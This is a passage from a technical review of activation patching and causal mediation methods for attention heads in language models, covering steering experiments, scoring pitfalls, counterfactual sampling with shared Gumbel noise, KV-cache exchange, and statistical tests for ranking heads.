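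score = log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

with the patch in place for both terms. This is denoising. For the model with 4,096 heads in the earlier example, 50 pairs with two responses each would take 409,600 patched runs.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared this ranking with four others: the gradient estimate of the same score, the score after setting each head to zero, the accuracy of linear probes, and random order. The probes are classifiers trained to distinguish the two kinds of response from one head's output. They tested each ranking in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters (SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2 13B and Qwen1.5-14B). In each model they steered the top 1% to 10% of heads, half the heads or all of them, at ten strengths.

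They also steered in three ways. One adds the average difference between a head's outputs on the two prompts, and another overwrites the output with a scaled average from the clean prompts. The third, representation fine-tuning, trains a small edit to produce the desired responses. Another language model judged the results, and a response counted as a success only if it fully expressed the concept and also got top marks for relevance and fluency. These are the success rates for two tasks in SOLAR, and the average over all models, tasks and steering methods:

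| Task and steering method | Patching | Gradient estimate | Zeroing | Probes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse, difference added | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Verse, output overwritten | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy, difference added | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Sycophancy, output overwritten | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Average over everything | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

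The averages are low partly because they cover every steering strength and every number of heads. With the best settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time on every task and model except refusal in SOLAR. But Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found these settings on the same 50 prompts they had used to rank the heads.

Patching has a clear advantage on verse when the steering adds the difference, but probes do better in SOLAR when the steering overwrites the output. Sycophancy is a poor test of any ranking of the heads, because steering a random 3% of them achieved a 100% success rate. It is also unclear whether this task measures sycophancy. The patch carries information from a prompt in which the user hates the haiku, so a model that becomes more critical as a result may still be flattering the user by agreeing with them.

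Zeroing did no better than random selection, possibly because it selects heads that promote prose. A head gets a high score if removing it on the prose prompt makes the verse response relatively more likely. A head that passes on the instruction to write verse may contribute little on the prose prompt, so removing it there would change little.

### The missing baseline and a reversed sign

The score in Generative Causal Mediation is not yet an effect. The PIE is Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), and the score contains only the first term. Suppose that on the prose prompt, without a patch, the verse response has a log-probability of −200 and the prose response −40:

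| Head | Score | Score minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | −160 | 0 |
| A | −150 | +10 |
| B | −158 | +2 |
| C | −163 | −3 |

Subtracting the same −160 from every score doesn't change their order. The same is true of averages if every head's average covers the same pairs, so the omission doesn't affect which heads are in the top 5%. However, the scores alone don't show that A and B promote verse while C works against it, and a researcher who steers the top 5% can't tell how many of those heads help. The scores also can't be compared between tasks or models, because the baselines differ.

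Niu and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the unpatched value and then dividing by the total effect. *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis* (2025), an earlier workshop paper by the Generative Causal Mediation team, also describes the target as an intervention's effect on the difference between the two probabilities, which implies a baseline.

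The printed formula for the gradient estimate has a different problem. With g again standing for the gradient on the counterfactual prompt, the formula is

estimate = g · (counterfactual output − clean output)

The patch changes the head's output from its counterfactual value to its clean value, so the Taylor expansion requires the clean output minus the counterfactual one. For example, if the score is 2z and the patch raises the head's output z from 1 to 3, the score rises by 4, but the printed formula gives −4.

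As printed, the formula would rank the heads that most oppose verse at the top. Steering with the gradient ranking worked as well as steering with exact patching, so the experiments probably used the right sign and the error is only in the paper. Sun prints the same reversal, but it does not affect Sun's main measure, the rank correlation between two sets of scores, because reversing both sets leaves the correlation unchanged. Patching a few heads exactly and comparing the signs would show whether code written from either formula has the error.

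### Long responses and dominant tokens

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the effect of a patch can depend on the response's length. Suppose a patch's only effect is to damage the model slightly, lowering the log-probability of every token by 0.1. If the verse response has 20 tokens and the prose response has 100, their log-probabilities fall by 2 and 10. The verse log-probability minus the prose log-probability then rises by 8, and the head appears to promote verse strongly. Real responses can also differ substantially in length. In one example from Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, the model answers "What is sorrow?" in 31 words of prose before steering and 12 words of verse afterwards.

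Dividing each response's log-probability by its number of tokens removes this artifact, since both averages then fall by 0.1. But the score no longer measures how much a patch changes the probability of the whole response. If a patch raises a refusal's log-probability by 5, all at the first token, the refusal becomes about 148 times as likely whatever its length, but its average log-probability per token rises by 0.5 if it has 10 tokens and by 0.05 if it has 100.

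Normalising by length can also change the ranking of heads. Suppose one pair has 10-token responses and another has 100-token responses. Head A has an effect of 3 on the short pair and none on the long one, and head B has an effect of 5 on the long pair and none on the short one. B has the larger average effect (2.5 against 1.5), but A has the larger average effect per token (0.15 against 0.025). The score printed in Generative Causal Mediation uses the plain sum over tokens. Cutting both responses to the same number of tokens is often better than dividing by length, because the result is still the log-probability of a specific piece of text.

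A few tokens can dominate the sum even when the lengths match. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so a patch that reduces one token's probability from 10% to 0.0001% subtracts 11.5 from the sum. Raising the log-probability of 100 other tokens by 0.1 each adds only 10.

The opening of a response is especially likely to account for most of the change in its score. In the three-token example, "River" accounts for about two thirds of the change. Once the model has read a few lines of verse, it can continue in verse regardless of the prompt, because those lines show the style. Teacher forcing supplies these lines, so a head that carries the instruction from the prompt may have little effect on later tokens, even if the model would never have started the poem without that head.

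The important token can also be in the middle of the response. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, study long mathematical solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does the rest of the arithmetic correctly, in one case getting a determinant of 323 instead of 83. They replay the model's own solution with teacher forcing but measure only the logit difference between the two signs at the position of the error. A sum over the whole solution would add hundreds of terms that have little to do with the choice of sign.

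Plotting the average change at each token position before relying on the sum shows where the effect comes from. If almost all of it comes from the first two tokens, the experiment measures how the response begins, and the earlier single-token methods would measure this more simply.

### Whether the top heads are good places to steer

Generative Causal Mediation uses a head's indirect effect to decide where to steer. The results support this most strongly when the steering resembles the patch. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered by adding the average difference between head outputs, at least one of their three rankings (patching, gradients or zeroing) significantly beat the probes or random selection in 94% of comparisons. This fell to 78% for overwriting with an average and 44% for representation fine-tuning. Taking the best of three rankings favours their method, but the drop for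 fine-tuning suggests that a trained edit can produce the response from many different heads.

Steering every head at once, without scaling up the difference, often worked about as well as steering the selected ones, though this varied by model and task. Steering every head sometimes made responses less fluent or relevant. But on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, steering the smallest sets of selected heads tended to reduce accuracy the most, while steering all heads at low strength reduced it very little. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), however, steering a few heads in one layer controlled a model's persona with much less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream.

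The selected heads and steering vectors transferred unevenly to new prompts:

| Task | New prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | experts giving opinions on language research | 10–30% |
| Verse | creative writing prompts | 20–80% |
| Refusal | harmless instructions | 40–80% |

The drop is largest for sycophancy, which had seemed the easiest task. The test reuses both the heads and the vectors, so it doesn't show which failed to generalise. The vectors came from prompts about loving or hating a haiku, and may contain little that applies to a disagreement about research.

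### Finding a fact and changing it

The best-known evidence against using localisation to choose where to intervene comes from editing facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, such as the country a university is in. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject's name and restored the outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. They then made the model give a false answer using ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one layer.

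The effect of restoring a layer's output did little to predict where edits would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between this restoration effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the restoration effect raised this to 94.8%.

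ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But this can't be the whole reason. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The layer explained much less of the variance in these experiments, 58.5% on average, but the restoration effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The restoration effect added the most when the edit had to restore the right answer from the same noisy input, which was the goal most like the localisation experiment.

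Hase and colleagues conclude that restoring an output shows where the model carries the fact during a run, while editing shows where a change can override it. Since all layers add to the same residual stream, a change in one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. Their experiments cover feed-forward layers, short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they don't show that the same is true of attention heads.

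Wang and Veitch tested heads in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 of them, by trying to make its answers more truthful. Earlier researchers had used probes to select 16 heads and shifted their outputs by a fixed vector. With that method, editing the selected heads worked much better than editing random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, and 16 random heads often did as well as the selected ones. When they tried 24 single heads, five matched training the output matrices of all heads, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

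The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the score depends on the probabilities of fixed answers. So a head can matter slightly more than others for the probabilities that teacher forcing measures without mattering more for the text the model generates. But Wang and Veitch chose their heads with probes, and heads chosen by patching might have done better.

Agarwal and colleagues found a similar gap between models. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, to find the layer where the choice between plus and minus becomes strongest. In all five models, that layer was in the last quarter of the network in at least 70% of the confirmed errors. Subtracting a "minus" direction at selected late layers then changed between 4% and 93% of the wrong minus signs, depending on the model and task. Phi-4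 had the most consistent location but the lowest success rate, apparently because about 15 layers contribute to the sign and the wrong sign leads by a median of 17.8 logits on determinants.

The last quarter of a network is a rough location, so this is weaker evidence against precise localisation than the title suggests. The study also shows that a successful intervention may control something other than the intended behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same subtraction turned 95% of the correct minus signs in determinants into errors, so it was removing minus signs whether or not they were correct.

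Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), training only the layers found by localisation beat the default method in Qwen but failed in several other model families. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) selected token positions instead of layers, and steering at positions with a high predicted effect beat steering at random positions in 19 of 20 settings.

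*Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compared ways to predict how well steering will work. Localisation alone added little, and the best predictor was the model's response to a weak trial of the intervention. For attention heads, this suggests using the indirect effect to shortlist sets of heads, then steering each set weakly on new prompts and comparing the results with those from steering random heads and all heads.

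## Letting the patched model generate its own text

In ordinary use, a model writes its own response. A patch can then change the words as well as their probabilities, and each changed word becomes input for the next step. Scoring a fixed response leaves this effect out. Free generation includes it, but the outcome becomes random and someone has to judge the text. Free generation also mixes the head's influence through the changed words with its influence on later text that doesn't depend on those words.

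### Two routes to later text

One way a patch can affect later tokens is through the model's stored keys and values. Patching a head in layer 20 at the last prompt position changes the residual stream there from that layer upwards, which changes the position's keys and values in layer 21 and above. Attention heads read these vectors whenever the model processes a later token. Most software stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing the prompt at every step.

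The patch also changes the next-token distribution, so the sampler may pick a different token. The model then reads this token as input, and the new token would affect the rest of the text even if all the stored vectors returned to normal. Heads in the last layer can affect later text only through the sampled token, because the model has already computed every key and value for that position before their output enters the residual stream.

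Suppose a model writes either A or B and then gives an answer. Without the patch, it writes A with probability 0.6, and the right answer follows A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2. The patch lowers the probability of A to 0.3. Through the stored activations, it also lowers the probability of the right answer to 0.85 after A and 0.15 after B. The overall probability of a right answer is then

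without the patch: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

with the patch: 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.36

Combining one model's choice of token with the other's stored activations separates the routes:

| First token chosen by | Stored activations from | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| unpatched model | unpatched model | 0.62 |
| patched model | unpatched model | 0.41 |
| unpatched model | patched model | 0.57 |
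| patched model | patched model | 0.36 |

The total change is −0.26, of which −0.21 runs through the token and −0.05 through the stored activations. If a researcher had forced the model to begin with A, the probability of the right answer would have fallen only from 0.9 to 0.85.

The two parts add up because the stored activations lower the probability by 0.05 after either token. If they had lowered it by 0.1 after A and not at all after B, their effect would be −0.06 with the unpatched model's tokens and −0.03 with the patched model's.

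When a text ends in a short answer, a researcher can fill in this table for a real head. The model generates texts with and without the patch, then reruns each text with and without the patch, and the researcher records the answer's probability. The second row requires the head to be patched when the model generates the words but unpatched when it computes the stored vectors. The head is therefore another recanting witness, and separate runs provide the two states.

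### Patching the prompt or every step

With a KV cache, the software processes the whole prompt in one call, the prefill, and then makes a separate call for each new token. Researchers usually patch with a hook, a function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen component. A hook that overwrites "the last position" works as intended during the prefill. But in each later call, the new token is the only position, so the hook overwrites it too. The head then produces the same output at every token the model generates.

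Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoids this error by making the hook ignore any call with only one token. Without a KV cache, the software reprocesses the entire text at each step, so the hook has to reapply the patch at the original position every time, or the patch disappears after the first new token.

As with fixed responses, patching a head only on the prompt misses what the head contributes while the model generates text. Patching at every step includes that contribution, but it isn't obvious what to insert, because the head's output at the twelfth word of one response bears little relation to its output at the twelfth word of another.

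One solution is to replace the head's output with a fixed value, such as zero or an average. Another, closer to the PIE, is to run a second copy of the model on the clean prompt followed by the patched model's text so far, and copy the head's output from that run at each step. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) do something similar with keys and values, running two models side by side on each generated token.

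### A prompt-only patch that changes nothing

Senthil Kumar's June 2026 study shows how a prompt-only experiment works and how it can go wrong. It uses Qwen3 models, which can either write out their reasoning before answering or answer directly, and tests them on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Writing out their reasoning helped the models follow instructions about the whole response, such as a minimum word count, but made them worse at following exact local rules, such as avoiding commas.

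The patching experiment covers 215 cases in which a model with up to 14 billion parameters followed an instruction in one mode but not the other. For each case, Senthil Kumar took one component in one layer and replaced its outputs across the prompt with those from the successful mode. The model then wrote a complete new response of up to 4,096 tokens, always choosing the most probable token, and the program checked it again. These are the percentages of patches after which the model followed the instruction, averaged over layers:

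| Model | Instruction | Attention | Feed-forward | Whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | whole response | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.2 |
| 1.7B | local rule | 31.4 | 31.9 | 31.3 |
| 4B | whole response | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 4B | local rule | 58.3 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
| 8B | whole response | 18.9 | 20.1 | 19.8 |
| 8B | local rule | 37.4 | 37.9 | 38.1 |
| 14B | whole response | 14.1 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 14B | local rule | 43.5 | 43.4 | 44.4 |

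Senthil Kumar thinks the higher rates for local rules mean that the model more often represents the information relevant to those rules while reading the prompt, whereas instructions about the whole response depend more on the written reasoning.

The prompts printed in the appendix make this interpretation doubtful. The two modes use identical text, except that the direct mode adds an empty reasoning block at the end. Because of the causal mask, the model computes the same vectors in both modes at every position before that block. The patch covers only those positions, so it replaces each vector with a copy of itself, apart from rounding error.

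The changed responses must then have another cause. Tiny numerical differences can produce a different text over thousands of tokens, and the patched runs may have differed from the original runs in some technical detail. Either would explain why the rates are almost the same for attention, feed-forward layers and the whole stream, and why they vary little with depth. It would also explain why, in cases where any patch worked, about 77% of all patches did. Regenerating the responses with the same code but no patch would show how many change anyway.

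A valid version of this experiment could patch the final prompt position, matched by role, because that is where the modes differ. The appendix also describes an option for single heads that splits the vector into blocks after the output matrix, so each block would mix contributions from different heads. The reported results don't use this option.

### Drawing and scoring samples

Always taking the most probable token removes the sampling noise, but it no longer measures the change in the probability of a right answer. In the two-step example, the unpatched model would write A and answer correctly, while the patched model would write B and answer wrongly. The success rate would fall from 1 to 0, although the probability of a right answer falls by only 0.26. A patch that lowered the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.51 would not change the first token.

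With random sampling, the number of texts limits what a researcher can detect. For rates of 0.62 and 0.36, 100 independent texts in each condition give the difference a standard error of about 0.07, which is small enough to detect the total effect. The effect of −0.05 through the stored activations needs about 770 texts per condition to reach twice its standard error. Replaying the same texts with and without the patch, and reading the answer's probability instead of sampling an answer, needs far fewer texts. In the example, the probability falls by exactly 0.05 in every replayed text.

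Several responses to one prompt also contain less information than the same number of responses to different prompts. If outcomes for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, then 20 responses to one prompt estimate the average rate about as precisely as two responses to different prompts. Loos and Eberle draw 20 responses for each of 43 to 150 prompts and calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts, which accounts for this correlation.

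Testing all 4,096 heads of the earlier example model with 20 responses to each of 100 prompts would require generating 8.2 million texts. A more practical approach is to rank heads by their effect on fixed responses and generate text only for a shortlist. A shortlist of 50 heads requires 100,000 texts, plus the unpatched ones.

Programs can score free text reliably when the task has a checkable result, such as a number or the absence of commas. Searching for key phrases is less reliable, because a phrase can appear in a sentence that negates it. For open-ended behaviour, researchers often ask another language model to judge the text.

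The scoring also needs a separate category for degenerate text, such as endless repetition. When Loos and Eberle removed a fine-tuned model's ability to convert English sentences into a formal notation, 17–41% of the responses became endless repetitions. A simple success rate would count these responses as loss of that ability, although the patch had damaged the model more generally.

### Pairing texts by their sampling noise

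Average rates don't show what would have happened to a particular text under the patch. To answer that question, a researcher can generate the patched text with the same random noise as the original. The Gumbel-max trick makes this possible. At each step, the sampler adds an independent random number to every token's logit and picks the token with the highest sum:

token = argmax [z(t) + g(t)], where g(t) = −log(−log u(t))

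Each u(t) is a random number between 0 and 1, so g(t) follows a Gumbel distribution. This procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. Reusing the values of g in a patched run keeps the noise the same while the logits change.

In the two-step example, the log-probabilities can serve as logits. If the noise is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, the scores without the patch are −0.01 for A and −0.72 for B, so the model writes A. With the patch, they are −0.70 and −0.16, so it writes B. If the noise for A had been 1.5, the model would have written A in both runs. The patch changes the first token to B in half of the texts that begin with A, and never changes it from B to A. If the patched run used fresh noise, 54% of pairs would differ in their first token, compared with 30% when both runs use the same noise.

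Shared noise also makes averages more precise. The per-pair variance of the difference in how often the model writes A falls from 0.45 to 0.21, so a researcher needs fewer than half as many pairs for the same precision. The average effect stays the same. The benefit shrinks as the two texts diverge.

Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step, which takes much less memory than storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. Setting the same seed at the start isn't always enough, because if the model regenerates only the second half of a response, the generator reuses the numbers from the first half.

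For a text whose noise nobody recorded, Ravfogel and colleagues reconstruct possible noise values by hindsight sampling. At each position of the observed text:

1. Compute the unpatched model's logits, and draw a score for the token that actually occurs from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(z).
2. Draw a score for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the first score.
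3. Subtract each token's logit from its score to get its noise.

The patched model then generates a text with this noise, and with fresh noise if the text runs longer than the original. Many noise values are compatible with one text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of possible counterparts. The unpatched model must always reproduce the original text, which is a useful check of the code.

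### What paired texts have shown

Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to look for side effects of changing a model. They had GPT-2 XL or Llama 3 8B continue the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, then generated counterparts from edited, steered or further trained versions of the same model. An ideal edit would leave most of these texts unchanged. The most precise method, which rewrites single facts in the weights of GPT-2 XL, still changed the texts by 10–15%, measured by edit distance. In one Llama text, instruction tuning changed a weightlifter into a squash player.

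One of these edits changed the model's location for the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Among 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% of the counterparts mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. These figures understate how often the edited model would write "Rome" with fresh noise, because the researchers selected sentences that mention Paris, and the noise reconstructed from them tends to favour that word. The counterparts often differed in other ways too. In one, the founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and a pope was named as the founder.

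Chatzi and colleagues changed one token in a model's response and regenerated everything after it. Across 4,000 such changes in two 8-billion-parameter models, the new text was closer to the original when they reused the original sampling noise than when they drew new noise. Small changes could still alter a story. Renaming Captain Lyra to Maeve left the next sentence intact, but the captain later found her lost love instead of ending up alone.

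Text that the model writes can also serve as a mediator. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B invented 114 people with an income, listing attributes such as sex, marital status and occupation before the income. Changing a person's sex and regenerating everything after it gives the total effect on income. Changing the sex but keeping the attributes between it and the income fixed gives the direct effect. For most of the invented men, income stayed the same or fell when they were changed to women, and for most of the women it stayed the same or rose when they were changed to men. The original men and women had the same median income, so comparing the two medians would not have revealed this pattern.

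### Why data cannot settle the noise model

Shared noise requires an assumption about how the noise acts. In the two-step example, ordinary runs show that the model writes A 60% of the time without the patch and 30% of the time with it. These rates leave open how many of the texts that begin with A would begin with B under the patch. The figure could be anything from half to all of them:

| Noise model | A in both | A becomes B | B becomes A | B in both |
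|---|---|---|---|---|
| As few changes as possible (Gumbel-max) | 30% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Fresh noise for each run | 18% | 42% | 12% | 28% |
| As many changes as possible | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Every row gives the same rates of A and B in each condition. More runs would estimate those rates more precisely but couldn't favour one row over another.

Ravfogel and colleagues therefore defend Gumbel noise on other grounds. It is counterfactually stable, meaning the original token stays unless some other token's probability has grown relative to the original's. For example, if the model chose A when A had probability 0.6 and B had 0.4, it will choose A again at 0.7 and 0.3. They also show that if a sampler adds independent noise from the same distribution to every logit and picks the token with the highest total, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities when there are more than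 two tokens. But samplers can work in other ways, and other noise models are also counterfactually stable.

The choice of sampler affects results in practice. Chatzi and colleagues also tried the simple sampler that lays the probabilities end to end. Reusing its noise kept texts closer to the original than fresh noise did, but not as close as reusing Gumbel-max noise did.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, raise a different objection, that reused noise favours the original token even where it means something else. In their example, a model playing a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In a second scene, with a lion, option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the token-level noise from the first scene makes the model more likely to pick option 2 in the second, although it had chosen caution in the first.

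Their solution is to classify each action by its meaning, infer the noise at that level, and then choose an action in the new scene with the appropriate meaning. This kept meanings more consistent in a game and in generated biographies and Reddit comments. The improvement is partly built in, because the method conditions on the meaning it is meant to preserve, and it depends on the chosen categories. The objection is weaker when a patch leaves the prompt unchanged, because option 2 still means the same thing. It still applies once the texts diverge, because the same noise then acts on words in different sentences.

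As with single tokens, the choice of noise model doesn't affect an average PIE or TIE. Papers that make claims about individual texts should name the noise model used.

### Diverting a text after it has begun

Another way to study free generation is to patch between texts that the model wrote for the same prompt. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) sampled 20 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B to each of 61 prompts. For 27 of these prompts, the model gave at least two correct and two false responses. Since the prompt was the same, these differences came from the sampled tokens.

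Akarlar then replaced the residual stream at one layer and one step of a response with its value from a response of the other kind, and let the model continue. Each rate comes from 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts:

| Patch after the first generated token | Best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| False state into a correct response | 87.5% became false | 68.5% |
| Correct state into a false response | 33.3% became correct | 16.0% |

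When the model answered the prompts again without a patch, 10.4% of its responses were correct. Patching in a correct state from another prompt corrected 12.5% of false responses. Akarlar concludes that the model easily starts a false response but is hard to bring back to a correct one, which requires patching several steps in a row.

The asymmetry may be due more to the prompts than to the patch. The 10.4% is the right comparison for correcting false responses, but corrupting correct ones should be compared with how often correct responses turn false when the model continues them from the same point without a patch. Akarlar doesn't report that rate. If about nine in ten ordinary responses to these prompts are not correct, many of the correct ones might have turned false without the patch.

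The evidence for patching several steps is also weak. At layer 20, the correction rate rose from 12.5% (3 of 24 trials) with one patched step to 33.3% (8 of 24) with four. But another experiment at the same layer and step gave 29.2% (7 of 24) with a single patch. The study also replaced the entire stream, so it can't show which heads account for the difference.

### Exchanging stored keys and values

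Loos and Eberle isolate the stored-activation route more directly. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks, such as always answering in German. One version of the model, trained or original, then generated text using keys and values that the other had computed. The exchange covered one of three ranges:

- all prompt tokens except the last
- the whole prompt
- the whole prompt and every generated token

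When the original model chose each token but used the trained model's keys and values, it usually adopted habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests. Broader tendencies, such as flattery and harmful advice, also transferred substantially. For example, after training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned responses 7.2% of the time. The original model gave them 0.0% of the time on its own and 4.8% of the time when it used the trained model's keys and values for the whole text.

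Skills mostly did not transfer. When given the trained model's keys and values, the original model still couldn't extract records in the required format or convert sentences into formal notation. Giving the trained model the original model's keys and values removed most of its habits and tendencies but had less effect on its skills. For skills, the trained weights mattered mainly during generation.

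A few positions accounted for much of the effect. For the broader tendencies, including the last prompt token in the exchange made a large difference. Other important positions were in the system prompt and the formatting tokens around the user's message, which were identical in all the training examples.

These results suggest that a prompt-only patch may be enough to study tendencies, but not skills. This is an extrapolation, because the exchange involved differently trained weights and replaced the keys and values of all heads at once. The models relied less on stored keys and values when Loos and Eberle trained them at a higher learning rate or updated all the weights.

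### When the model writes out its reasoning

The token route has much more influence when the model writes out its reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on school-level arithmetic problems. They took the residual stream at one token of the model's written reasoning, inserted it at the end of a prompt that asked for only the answer, and let the model continue freely.

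Without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of the problems correctly in this direct mode. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, even though the written reasoning was right only 84.6% of the time. But a problem counts towards the 99.5% if any one of many patches works, and there is a patch for every reasoning token at about half the layers. If a useless patch produced the right answer 1% of the time, at least one of 300 independent attempts would succeed on 95% of problems. The success rate of individual patches, which was about 20–31% depending on the depth, is a better guide.

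The content of the vectors clearly mattered. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the vectors behind successful patches with random ones of the same length, only 20.7% of the patches still worked. The evidence that the vectors contained the solution is weaker. In Llama, patches with vectors from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter, when the model had done more of the calculation. Patches with vectors from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with only 13.2% for vectors from the numbers in calculations.

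Patches from verbs and names also tended to make the model write out its reasoning, while patches from mathematical tokens produced short answers that were rarely right. A successful patch may therefore often carry the instruction to reason step by step. The model would then solve the problem in the text it writes, so the patch would affect the answer through the generated tokens.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* patched attention-head outputs from a run with reasoning into a run without it, just after the words "The answer is". It measured the next-token distribution, so the model had no chance to reason after the patch. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect, but patching a selected set together moved the distribution towards that of the reasoning run. Outputs from other problems had a weaker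 effect in the same direction, so part of what these heads carry is probably not specific to the problem.

A study from October 2026 compares direct and reasoned answers after removing the same heads. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, showed vision-language models two sample pictures with a common pattern, such as small–large–small. The models then had to choose between picture A, with the same pattern but new objects, and picture B, with familiar objects in a different pattern, or the reverse. Patching single heads in Gemma-4-26B identified a few that strongly affected the choice. The researchers then set the most important ones to zero:

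| Heads set to zero | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest head | 86.7% | 100% |
| Three strongest heads | 50% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of a condition's 60 judgements in which the model chose the picture with the same pattern. Choosing at random would give 50%. The three heads are therefore necessary for direct answers on these trials but not for answers after written reasoning. A score of 100% on 60 judgements is compatible with a true rate as low as about 94%.

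Minegishi and colleagues conclude that written reasoning reaches the answer by a route that bypasses the heads for abstract relations. But their two prompts shared the same pattern and differed in whether the matching picture was A or B, so a simpler explanation is that heads with large effects may carry the letter of the right answer to the final position, rather than the relation itself. Written reasoning can state that letter in the text, where other heads can copy it.

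The researchers could help decide between these explanations by giving the ablated model the intact model's reasoning, cut off just before it names a picture. If the ablated model still chose correctly, it would have used the description of the pattern. If it chose correctly only once the text had named the letter, the three heads would more likely be carrying the letter.

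## Checking a ranking of heads

A sweep always produces a ranking, even if no head has any effect. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads, each with a true average PIE of zero, and each head's estimate, averaged over 100 prompt pairs, has a standard error of 0.05. Chance alone will give the top head an estimated PIE of about 0.16. The first check is therefore whether a head's effect is larger than the choice of prompts could produce.

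### Error from the choice of prompts

If a head's PIE averages 0.12 over 100 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.22. The bootstrap gives a similar interval without a formula. The researcher draws 100 pairs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

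Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If 100 pairs come from only five templates and the head responds differently to each template, the researcher should resample whole templates. Five templates allow only 126 different resamples, so drawing more resamples can't make up for having so few templates. The interval from resampling is typically more than a third narrower than the standard t interval for five values.

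Xu and colleagues selected heads with a sign-flip permutation test. Their main task was a reverse dictionary, in which a model sees descriptions paired with words and has to name the word for a new description. For a single head, the test has three steps:

1. Record the head's effect on each prompt pair and compute the average.
2. Multiply each pair's effect by +1 or −1 at random and compute the average again.
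3. Repeat step 2 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of averages, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

The test assumes that if the head had no real effect, a positive effect on any pair would be as likely as a negative effect of the same size. With five pairs, all showing positive effects, only one of the 32 possible sign patterns gives an average as high as the observed one, so the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. Flipping the signs uses stored numbers, so it requires no further runs of the model.

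A head can have a small p-value without being important. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error in the example falls to 0.005, so a PIE of 0.02 is clearly significant even though it changes the odds between two answers by only 2%. Researchers should therefore also set a minimum effect size before looking at the results.

### Testing 1,024 heads at once

If none of a model's 1,024 heads had an effect, testing each at the 0.05 level would produce about 51 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The probability of any false positive is then at most 5%.

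With B random sign flips, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching such a low threshold takes at least 20,479 flips. With only that many, a single flipped average as large as the real one would make the head fail, so 200,000 flips are safer. The test also needs at least 15 prompt pairs, because 14 pairs have only 16,384 sign patterns, too few for any head to reach the threshold.

The maximum-statistic method gives the same protection with fewer flips. In each round, the researcher flips the signs of whole prompt pairs, using the same flips for every head, then recomputes all 1,024 averages and keeps only the largest. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the threshold for every head. Xu and colleagues used 5,000 rounds, which is enough here because 250 of the maxima lie above the threshold. With 5,000 rounds, the p-value cannot fall below 0.0002, so no head would pass the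 Bonferroni threshold. The maximum-statistic method also accounts for heads whose effects rise and fall together, while Bonferroni treats them as separate tests.

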